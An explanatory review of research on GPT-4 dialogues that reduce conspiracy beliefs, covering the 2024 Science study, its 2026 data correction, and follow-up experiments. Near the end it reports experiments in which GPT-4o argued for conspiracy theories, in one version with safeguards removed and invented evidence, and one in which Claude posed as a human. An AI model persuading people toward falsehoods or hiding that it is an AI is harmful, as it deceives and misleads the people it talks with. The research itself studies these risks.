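# Reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with GPT-4: the study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand

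## The question and the design of the experiments

In September 2024 the journal *Science* published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They define a conspiracy theory as one that explains events by a secret, malevolent plot among powerful people. A few such theories are true, but most are not, and by past estimates as many as half of Americans believe at least one. The researchers had believers discuss their theory for a few minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write replies. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later.

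Psychologists had mostly expected the opposite. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue, Bonnefon and Bago (2024) wrote that the results "challenge conventional wisdom", and Neuroscience News quoted Costello as being "quite surprised at first". In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which cited inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data of September 2026 still show a drop in belief of about 20%.

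### Two views of conspiracy belief

The conventional view, proposed by psychologists, is that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs for control over their surroundings, certainty, security, and the feeling of being unusual in knowing what others don't. Group identity also plays a role, since believing a theory about what the other side is hiding can be part of belonging to one's own side. Costello told the Los Angeles Times, in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their…* (2024), that a secret society running everything is in some sense a more comfortable thought than chaos.

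If that is right, facts should do almost nothing to change believers' minds unless their needs or loyalties change first. People who want to believe will ignore contrary facts or explain them away, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Conspiracy theories make this unusually easy, because a believer can take missing evidence as proof of how well the plotters hid it.

Costello and his co-authors suspected a more ordinary explanation. As Costello put it in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), "people just didn't have the right information". A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and its believers usually think they have evidence for it. Committed believers often know far more about the subject than the friend who argues with them, even if much of what they know is wrong. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a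 general rebuttal may answer arguments that neither of them relies on.

A later experiment gives some direct support to that last premise. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues counted the claims that 112 participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are working to replace white Christians. 60% of the claims were each made by only one participant. The share was lower for other theories, down to 31% for theories about George Soros and the Rothschild family, but even that leaves many arguments that no leaflet would cover.

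A fair test of whether evidence can reduce conspiracy beliefs needs a debater who knows a lot about many subjects and can answer each believer's particular reasons. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand said that finding human experts for such a range of theories is impossible in practice. A language model made the experiment feasible. But no group in the study talked with a human debunker, so the design cannot show that an AI changes beliefs better than a well-informed person would.

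A large fall in belief would be strong evidence against the strong form of the needs view, according to which facts are virtually useless. Costello and colleagues concede that it would not show that needs play no part. It also would not explain how people came to hold the beliefs, a complaint that Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, made to the Los Angeles Times when he compared such interventions to an ambulance waiting at the bottom of a cliff.

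### The record of earlier interventions

Earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief had done little. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 273 effect sizes from many studies, with an average effect of g = 0.16. This means that people who received an intervention ended up, on average, about a sixth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of the ratings) lower in conspiracy belief than people who did not. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be about 5 points. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, also reported "modest reductions" from a meta-analysis, with fact-checking and alternative explanations among the methods that achieved them.

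Costello and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work had a different goal, so comparing their 2024 result with g = 0.16 does not show that AI beat every earlier method. Some researchers showed people a conspiratorial argument and then debunked it, which tests whether a correction can undo an idea people met minutes earlier. Others tried to make people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general, before they met any. Still others presented arguments against one theory to randomly chosen online workers, many of whom would have had little belief in it to reduce. Costello and colleagues wanted to change believers' minds about a theory the believers had chosen themselves. There was little evidence that anyone had managed this, but the 273 effect sizes were also weaker evidence than they seemed that it could not be done.

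### The procedure

The researchers ran the first experiment in January 2024 and the second, in two waves, in February and March. They preregistered both, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data. They recruited Americans from an online pool of paid survey-takers to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, and used a short writing task to screen out people whose answers were incoherent.

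Each participant then described a conspiracy theory they found credible (the focal conspiracy) and, on the next page, the evidence or events that had led them to it. The open question avoids a weakness of fixed lists, which can only measure belief in the theories the researchers included. It also lets the model respond to the participant's specific reasons.

The first experiment included a fixed list, the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI), with 15 well-known theories on subjects such as the moon landings and the death of Princess Diana. Participants rated these before naming their own theory. The researchers later worried that the list might have suggested theories to participants, so in the second experiment they left it out, defined the concept of a conspiracy theory in neutral terms and asked participants whether they found any such theory compelling. They also disabled pasting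 so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers.

GPT-4 Turbo then condensed each answer into one sentence. The researchers told it to state the belief as a plain assertion that the participant would accept, without giving the supporting evidence or calling it a conspiracy theory. The participant rated this sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), with 50 meaning "uncertain".

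At this stage the researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who had not described a genuine conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below the midpoint, or whose belief the model had summarised wrongly. They used GPT-4 Turbo to classify which answers counted as conspiracy theories. Costello coded 200 of the answers by hand as a check, and the agreement was good (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In the version published in 2024, 72.2% of the 1,055 people who completed the opening measures of the first experiment qualified as believers. The corrected archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 748 participants after screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. These exclusions all depended on what people wrote or rated before the conversation, so the conversation could not have influenced who stayed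 in.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the believers to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control group. To avoid deception, they told both groups that they would be talking to an AI. Earlier studies had typically found people less receptive to corrections and advice labeled as coming from an AI, so the disclosure, if it had any effect, probably made persuasion harder.

The model's arguments depended on its system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model receives before a conversation and that the user does not see. In the treatment group, the prompt told the model to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the conspiracy theory. It named the theory, gave the user's rating out of 100, and instructed the model to persuade the user "based on their own reasoning", in simple language and in a way that let people reflect. The participant's written reasons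 followed as the first message. The prompt did not mention evidence or tell the model to be accurate. The model had no internet access, so any facts it used came from its training.

The conversation had three rounds, each with a message from the model and a reply from the participant. The model's messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, and appeared all at once after a loading screen. The exchange took 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards the participant rated the one-sentence summary again. In the first experiment the researchers also repeated the BCTI, and they contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months.

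### One participant's conversation

Nieman Lab printed one conversation in full. The participant believed that aliens had appeared at a shopping mall in Miami. The participant wrote that every police officer in the city had turned up, which made no sense for what the media called a fight among juveniles, and that a video showed what looked like an alien. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief as saying that aliens had been at the mall and that the media had passed the event off as a juvenile fight. The participant rated this summary at 78.

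The model politely addressed each reason in turn. It wrote that police often send many officers to a crowded place as a precaution, that a video can mislead through editing, costumes or shadows, and that a real visit by aliens would have drawn attention from scientists around the world. The participant objected that a photo showed a figure surrounded by police, yet nobody was arrested, and asked why the place was so brightly lit. In the second round the model replied that police use bright lights to see what is going on, and that the figure might have been someone whom officers questioned and released. It added that an overblown fight is a simpler explanation than a secret alien encounter. The participant agreed that it was perhaps "just an overblown altercation". In the last round the model mostly encouraged the participant to stay curious, and the participant's second rating was 12.

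This drop is far bigger than the average, and the conversation is a slightly odd example of "counterevidence". The model gave hardly any facts about that evening in Miami, but it offered ordinary explanations that could account for what the participant had seen, and these were enough. Other conversations relied on specific facts. The Los Angeles Times describes a participant who doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, because it does not melt steel. The model replied that the fuel burns at up to 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, which weakens steel enough for a building to collapse. Someone who thought Lee Harvey Oswald lacked the skill to shoot President Kennedy learned that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in the Marines and had fired from only about 90 yards. *Can AI wrest us from the grip of conspiracy theories?* (McGirt, 2024) describes a participant who began 100%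 sure that the US government had staged the attacks of September 11, 2001, and ended at 40%.

### What the control group rules out

None of these before-and-after accounts is strong evidence on its own, because people's ratings change even without an intervention. John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, told Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* about a seven-month study in Australia and New Zealand in which some people went back and forth between believing and not believing conspiracy theories. Someone who joins an experiment on a day when they feel convinced may be less convinced the next day regardless of what happens in the experiment.

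The admission rule makes this worse. Someone whose rating is usually around 45 but happens to be 55 that day is admitted, and is likely to give a lower rating next time. Someone who usually says 55 but happens to say 45 is excluded from the analysis, so their likely rise can't offset the other person's fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it would lower the average belief rating even if the conversation with the AI had no effect.

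Control participants had to pass the same entry rule and rated their own theories twice in the same way, so drift and regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. They talked with the same model, but instead about their experience of the American medical system, about firefighters, or about whether cats or dogs are better. The prompts for all three topics told the model to avoid conspiracy theories, politics and religion.

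The pets conversation is the cleverest of these, since the prompt made it "an exercise in disagreement and debate", so its participants also spent several minutes with an AI that argued against them. If contradiction alone unsettled people enough to lower their ratings, ratings should have fallen more in this group than in the other two control groups. The researchers found no significant difference among the three control topics, so they pooled the groups. Each had only 13–14% of the sample, however, so they could have missed a small difference.

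It is harder to exclude the possibility that participants changed their ratings to please the researchers. Someone who has just read three long messages against a theory can guess that the researchers want a lower second rating, while someone who has been defending dogs in a control conversation has no such hint. Rabb and colleagues later added a group who read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but received no arguments against it, and their ratings changed little. Rabb and colleagues also cite studies that found very little such compliance in online survey experiments. These findings are reassuring, though a short notice surely puts less pressure on people than eight minutes of argument.

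The control conversations also leave open which part of the dialogue reduced belief. Everyone in the study wrote down their reasons for believing, but only the treatment group went on thinking about them for three more rounds. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports that believers became less convinced after reflecting on their reasons or their doubts, without being given new facts. Those are before-and-after changes and may include some regression to the mean. Still, they are a reason not to attribute the whole effect to the evidence GPT-4 presented based on this design alone. The researchers later ran separate experiments on the question.

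### How to read the effect sizes

Suppose the treatment group's average belief falls from 80 to 64, while the control group's falls from 80 to 78. The point change is 16 in the treatment group and 2 in the control group. The percentage change is the point change divided by the starting belief, which is 20% in the treatment group and 2.5% in the control group. The effect of the dialogue is the difference between the two point changes, here 14 points. The "about 20%" in the headlines is the percentage change in the treatment group, without subtracting the small drop in the control group. It is also an average, so it does not mean that one believer in five gave up the theory.

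Cohen's d divides the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, so researchers can compare studies that use different scales. Costello and colleagues use the standard deviation of the ratings before the conversation. If that standard deviation is 14 points, the 14-point effect in the example gives d = 1, which psychologists would call large. The g in the meta-analysis is nearly the same measure, with a correction for small samples.

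The effect size d is the change in ratings divided by their standard deviation. That standard deviation is small here because the study included only believers, whose starting ratings were all in the upper half of the scale. In a random sample of the public, with ratings from 0 to 100, the standard deviation might be 30, and the same 14-point change would give a d of only about 0.47. For an experiment on believers, the point change is therefore the safer number to remember.

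## What the two experiments found and what was corrected

### The main results as published in 2024

Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the first experiment, belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a control conversation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 13.8 to 19.7 points. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they checked all their data again.

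The second experiment gave a smaller effect of 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Fewer people named a conspiracy theory they believed, 64.6% compared with 72.2% in the first. This fits the researchers' worry about the fixed list, although they had also changed the wording of the question.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Lucid sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers after screening, as published in 2024 | 774 | 1,553 | 101 |
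| Believers after screening, corrected in 2026 | 748 | 1,346 | – |
| Effect in points, as published in 2024 | 16.8 | 12.3 | 11.0 (no control group) |
| Cohen's d, as published in 2024 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Percentage fall, treatment and control, as published in 2024 | 21.4% and 1.0% | 19.4% and 2.9% | 12.5%, no control |

The values of d in the two main experiments look very large next to the 0.16 from the earlier meta-analysis, partly because everyone started above 50, which limited the spread of scores. A fall of 16.8 points with a d of 1.15 implies a standard deviation of only about 14.6 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the same fall would have given a d of 0.56.

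Most participants were also still believers at the end. In the first experiment, the treatment group's average rating fell from about 84 to about 66. Among treated believers, 27.4% finished below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. MIT Sloan's press release described about one in four participants as having "disavowed" their theory, which is too strong, because someone who moves from 80 to 45 has gone from thinking the theory is probably true to being unsure about it.

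Costello and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how they measured belief. Participants had written out their reasons for a belief before first rating it, which may have changed their rating. But for 303 people in the first experiment, the focal conspiracy closely resembled a BCTI item they had rated before writing anything. Belief in those items fell by 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. The researchers also tried a stricter definition of a conspiracy theory, keeping only statements that GPT-4 Turbo classified as one under every version of the instructions. The effects were then slightly larger, at 17.2 and 13.9 points.

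The sample from Lucid is weaker evidence. Lucid is a survey supplier whose respondents mostly take non-academic surveys and often pay little attention. Belief fell by 11.0 points from an average of 87.8, which the researchers present as a replication, but all 101 participants had the debunking dialogue, so there was no control group. Ratings in the control groups of the main experiments fell by only 1–3%, so drift and regression to the mean probably explain little of the 11 points. A bigger problem is that only 211 of the 901 people who entered the survey passed the attention checks and began the dialogue. Because the researchers had removed the inattentive majority, we can't learn much about inattentive people from the result.

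### Ten days and two months later

Participants in the first experiment rated the same sentence again at the two follow-ups, and the average had barely changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change, as published in 2024, was 0.6 points at 10 days and 0.03 points at two months. The confidence interval at two months extended only about 2 points in either direction, so any return of belief was very slow.

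Fourteen percent of participants did not complete the follow-up, and people who had returned to their old belief might have been less willing to answer. Costello and colleagues therefore made a cautious estimate, assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their starting rating. The effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9).

The 14% is hard to reconcile with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's own account of the method, in which about 16% of participants had dropped out at 10 days and about 32% at two months. The discrepancy does not change the conclusion much, because even if a third of the participants had lost the whole effect and everyone else had kept it, the average effect would still be about 11 points.

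Before the conversation, the treated participants who later dropped out believed about as strongly as those who stayed. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the people GPT-4 persuaded were more likely to return. All of the two-month evidence comes from the first experiment, because the researchers did not follow up the second.

### Other theories and intended behaviour

In the first experiment, the researchers used the BCTI ratings to test whether the dialogue also affected belief in theories it had not discussed. They left out any item that matched the participant's focal conspiracy. In the results published in 2024, average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group (d = 0.21). Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

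These changes are small partly because the average rating on the list had been under 40, which left little belief to lose. When the researchers looked only at theories that a participant had rated above the midpoint beforehand, belief fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 points in the control group. The fall in the control group is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked out theories with high first ratings. Subtracting it leaves a fall of about 6 points due to the dialogue. The gap between the groups at two months was 5.34 points (2.3 to 8.4).

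A conversation about the moon landings could also make someone doubt a theory about Princess Diana. Perhaps participants learned to judge such claims better, or perhaps they just became warier of anything that sounds like a conspiracy. The researchers could test this because their list of theories included three true conspiracies: the CIA's mind-control experiments known as MK Ultra, a US military plan called Operation Northwoods to stage attacks and blame Cuba, and the tobacco industry's deception about smoking. If people's judgment improved, the gap between their belief in the true and the false theories should have widened. It widened by 1.46 points more than in the control group, but this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The evidence therefore leans towards better judgment but doesn't rule out general wariness.

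In the second experiment, the researchers asked about behaviour instead. After a debunking dialogue, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their focal conspiracy, by 0.39 standard deviations, as published in 2024. They were also more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it, by 0.42. Their interest in joining a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but not significantly, and few had been interested to begin with.

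These are all statements of intention, made minutes after an AI had argued against the theory, and participants could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The researchers also tried to measure a real action by asking GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each participant's theory and then asking the participant to sign it. But many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For someone who thought that the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition demanding more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. When crowd workers later checked 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 199 to be opposed to the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure.

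### Who changed their minds

The topic of the theory made surprisingly little difference. Costello and colleagues sorted the focal conspiracies into 12 common types and found a significant effect for all but one, with no significant variation between types. In the figures published in 2024, belief fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and by 11.8 points more for theories about COVID-19. Resistance should have appeared on these two topics if political loyalty made people immune to evidence.

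Personal importance mattered more. Participants in the second experiment rated from 0 to 8 how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points, less than half the average, and the confidence interval (0.3 to 11.4) only just excluded zero. The view that conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs predicts a smaller effect in this group. Its strong form predicts no effect at all, which the data narrowly contradict.

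The dialogues also worked better on people who trusted generative AI and on people who trusted institutions. Age, education, political orientation and the other characteristics the researchers tested had no consistent influence in the same analysis. Even among the tenth of the sample with the highest BCTI scores, who believed nearly everything on it, belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 9.1 points more than in the control group (2.7 to 15.4).

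After seeing the results, the researchers also used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to estimate the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics. The estimates ranged from a fall of 6.6 points to one of 20.5, so the dialogues seemed to reduce belief in every kind of participant. Individual estimates deserve less confidence, because the forest gave a typical fall of 15.4 points for the top 5% on the BCTI, while the direct comparison gave 9.1 points for the top 10%.

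All of these people had volunteered for paid surveys. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the dialogues on people who take part in conspiracy groups or go to their events, and those people may be more committed than anyone in the sample.

### Accuracy and true conspiracies

To check whether GPT-4 Turbo had used false claims to persuade people, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims it had made in example conversations about 11 major types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias in any of them.

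If the 128 claims were a random sample of everything the model wrote, finding none false would mean that the real share of false claims was probably below about 2.3%. But the researchers chose the conversations as representative examples, and claims from the same conversation are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A claim-by-claim check also can't detect an argument that leaves out an inconvenient fact. Still, it seems very unlikely that the model got its results mainly by making things up.

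The system prompt told the model to argue against the participant's theory whether or not it was true. In the second experiment, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as MK Ultra or the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which the US government misrepresented a naval clash off Vietnam. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group. Costello and colleagues report that this differed significantly from the effect on other theories, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that the model can only talk people out of false beliefs.

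The sample is far too small for that. With perhaps 20 people in the analysis, the confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The significant difference is also odd, because the researchers give it an interval only about 25 points wide. A difference between two effects should normally be at least as uncertain as either effect alone.

The rest of the sample offers better evidence. Belief in the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated least plausible, nearly a third of the total, fell by 16.3 points. For the 5.9% it rated fairly plausible, a mixture of true statements and harmless speculation, belief fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The model seems to have been less persuasive when it had a weaker case, though the same model rated the theories' plausibility.

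### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize for the most outstanding paper of the year. Three months later the authors told the journal about problems with the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The journal published its expression of concern in June.

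In the notice, Phelan explained that the authors had learned of inconsistencies that made some published values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the manuscript described, and that an error in merging code had inserted extra rows into the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis that started again from the raw data, and reported that its results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal began its own evaluation.

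Some of the problems were visible in the paper. In the accepted manuscript, the authors list their exclusions from the first experiment and report 774 remaining participants, but subtracting the exclusions gives 753. The percentage in the main text implies about 762. For the second experiment, they report a sample of 1,553, but their counts of men, women and others add up to 1,407. The missing 146 are probably the people the authors said they had excluded because GPT-4 Turbo had summarised their belief wrongly.

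Costello told Retraction Watch that "none of the findings or conclusions will change". Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who has reproduced the results with his students in two experiments, thought the journal could have avoided the episode. He said journals should rerun the analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting a paper.

Costello and colleagues released the corrected data on September 29, 2026. The data cover 2,094 believers, of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The abstract published in 2024 had given 2,190 believers. The new abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months, spillover to unrelated theories and changes in intended behaviour. The researchers have recalculated 16.8, 12.3 and the other effect sizes from 2024, and they refer readers to a summary table in a larger package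 on the research archive Zenodo for the corrected values.

If the correction only removed 26 people from the first experiment, then even if all 26 were treated believers whose ratings had dropped from 84 to 0, the average fall among the remaining treated believers would still be about 14 points. The second experiment shrank by about 200 people, too many for the same argument to work, so the case for its result depends on the authors' reanalysis.

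The authors also kept their original restrictions on who counted in the follow-ups and calculated standard errors as the original code had. The 2024 text describes a different method, which allows ratings to vary more in one group than in another. Switching between the two methods would change the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. The description of the new tables as final comes from Costello and colleagues, not from *Science*.

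## Experiments on why the dialogues work

A debunking dialogue has many features that could change someone's mind. It presents evidence, but it is also polite, patient and very long, and it comes from a machine that people may see as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time to find out which ones matter.

### Eight versions of the dialogue

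In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who rated their focal conspiracy at 50 or higher talked with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the dialogue. The baseline version closely copied the original treatment. The last column of the table covers only people who started above the midpoint.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) | Ended below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
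| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Just-the-Facts | The prompt asked for accurate information and did not mention persuasion | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Concise | The prompt asked for messages as short as possible | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence that participants rated left out their evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
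| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| No Facts | The prompt forbade evidence and reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |

Only No Facts differed reliably from the baseline. Its prompt told the model to persuade without "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other reasoning, while still presenting the theory as false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11.

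The most useful comparison is between No Facts and Just-the-Facts. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rated the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, the No Facts messages scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on factual and reasoned rebuttal, but about the same on rapport. The Just-the-Facts messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport and about the same on rebuttal. Removing the facts and reasoning eliminated about two-thirds of the fall in belief, while removing the warmth had no detectable effect on it. None of the versions was unpleasant, however, and Rand told Nieman Lab that he would bet on a weaker effect if the AI were "outright rude".

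The 2025 abstract of *Just the facts* described the No Facts result as a "null effect". The 2026 version reports a small but significant fall of 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3). However, this experiment had no control group, and in the researchers' second experiment the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points without any debunking. Subtracting that leaves about 2.4 points, too close to zero to tell whether the stories and sympathy had any effect.

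The No Facts prompt ruled out logic, sources and alternative explanations as well as specific facts, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these. The prompt would have ruled out the ordinary explanations that convinced the participant who had believed in aliens at a Miami mall. It also had the model insist that participants were wrong without explaining why, which can be irritating, and this may account for some of the gap between the versions.

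Differences between individual conversations also suggest that evidence persuaded people. Belief fell by about 4.9 points more for each standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal in the model's first message, and by 3.2 points more for each standard-deviation increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These are correlations, and GPT-4 may have used more facts against theories that were easier to refute. Still, when the researchers asked participants who had lowered their ratings what had persuaded them, most said it was the evidence.

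The number of facts seems to matter less. In the Concise conversations, GPT-4 wrote an average of 588 words instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but belief fell by at least as much. So GPT-4 probably did not succeed mainly by making more claims than people could answer.

The Abstracted Summary version tested whether participants in the original study could have lowered their ratings because they conceded a detail, while still believing in the conspiracy. This was possible because the sentence they rated often included their own evidence. Leaving that evidence out did not shrink the effect.

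The experiment could have missed smaller differences between the baseline and the other versions. Each version had only 127–164 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 6–7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. For example, telling people that the AI is trying to change their minds might make it somewhat less persuasive. But the experiment makes it unlikely that apparent neutrality, friendliness or length accounts for most of the effect.

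### One message instead of a dialogue

The second experiment tested whether the persuasion requires a conversation. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 903 participants to a full dialogue with GPT-5.2, a single message from the same model, or a control conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%), so most of the persuasion doesn't require back-and-forth, though it may help a little.

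That single message still responded to the reasons the participant had written down. Neither experiment tested good but generic evidence, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on tailoring. This matters in practice because a generic message could be printed on a leaflet.

### Does it matter who delivers the evidence?

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts work only because an AI presents them. People may see an AI as having no side, or find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. Of the 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and the rest discussed another belief that most experts would reject. The researchers told some participants that they would talk to an AI and others to an "expert", and varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a human-like style. Belief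 in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

GPT-4o wrote every reply, whatever the label, so this study, like the original, does not show that AI debunks better than a person would. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that a human with the same knowledge could probably have achieved a similar reduction. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

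The label was also ambiguous, since an "expert" does not have to be human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ significantly between those who described a human and those who suspected an AI.

A later experiment contradicts the finding that the label makes no difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Two treatment groups discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. One group knew they were talking to an AI. The other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers added delays and occasional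 spelling mistakes to make this believable. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with the human label.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people are warier of AI on health, and that its reputation may have worsened since the earlier experiment. Another possible reason is that they excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. They made no equivalent exclusion in the AI-label group, so the people left in the human-label group may have been more trusting. Boissin and colleagues avoided this possible bias by keeping the doubters in their main analysis, although their label was less convincing.

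Neither experiment supports the idea that the dialogues work because people defer to a machine, though trust in AI does make some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 participants in total). They estimated an effect of 10.7 points for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, and 17.4 points for people one standard deviation above. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) also reports that models are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased.

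At average levels of trust, the pooled analysis estimates the effects of the two 2024 experiments at 17.0 and 12.8 points, close to the 16.8 and 12.3 originally published.

### Reflection and values

Meyer and colleagues' chatbot seems to be a counterexample, because it lowered belief without presenting any facts. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, they surveyed 2,036 Americans. Those in the conspiracy groups rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each person the researchers picked a theory that person had rated 6 or higher. The chatbot imitated street epistemology, in which one person asks another how they arrived at a belief and how reliable that method is. It asked participants for their reasons and then for their doubts. Two other groups had no chatbot; one wrote down their reasons and the other their reservations. Belief fell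 in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

It is unclear how much of this fall came from reflection and how much from regression to the mean, because no group rated a theory twice without reflecting on it. A fourth group wrote down reservations about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in those claims fell about as much. Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens both conspiracy beliefs and other beliefs, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

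The Belief-First version in *Just the Facts* offers a small randomised test of whether writing out one's reasons weakens a belief. Participants in that version gave their first rating before writing out their evidence, and those in the baseline version gave it afterwards. If the writing greatly weakened belief, the baseline group's first ratings should have been much lower. They averaged 80.5, compared with 82.5 in the Belief-First group, and the difference was not significant. The test is imperfect because both groups had already briefly explained their theory, and the data are still consistent with an effect of up to about 5 points.

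Reflection also had no significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded third of Meyer and colleagues' participants. In the original experiments, GPT-4 Turbo's arguments did lower belief among people with the highest BCTI scores. The two studies measured conspiracy-mindedness differently, but the contrast suggests that evidence can persuade such people even when reflection alone does not.

The other possible complication comes from *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026). Before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One dialogue tailored information to the participant, and another tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than a control conversation or a simple statement that the theory was incorrect, and the two dialogues did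 not differ significantly in their effect.

The AI fact-checked participants' claims in the values dialogue too, so this result suggests only that the choice between the two kinds of tailoring matters little, not that facts are unimportant. The comparison with the simple statement is more informative, because it shows that the dialogues did more than tell people they were wrong.

### Does the evidence have to be true?

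All these results are about what persuades people, which isn't necessarily what is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The AI then argued either against the theory or for it. The researchers call arguing for it "bunking". An AI fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

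The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, and the sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. The results were similar in the second experiment, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9.

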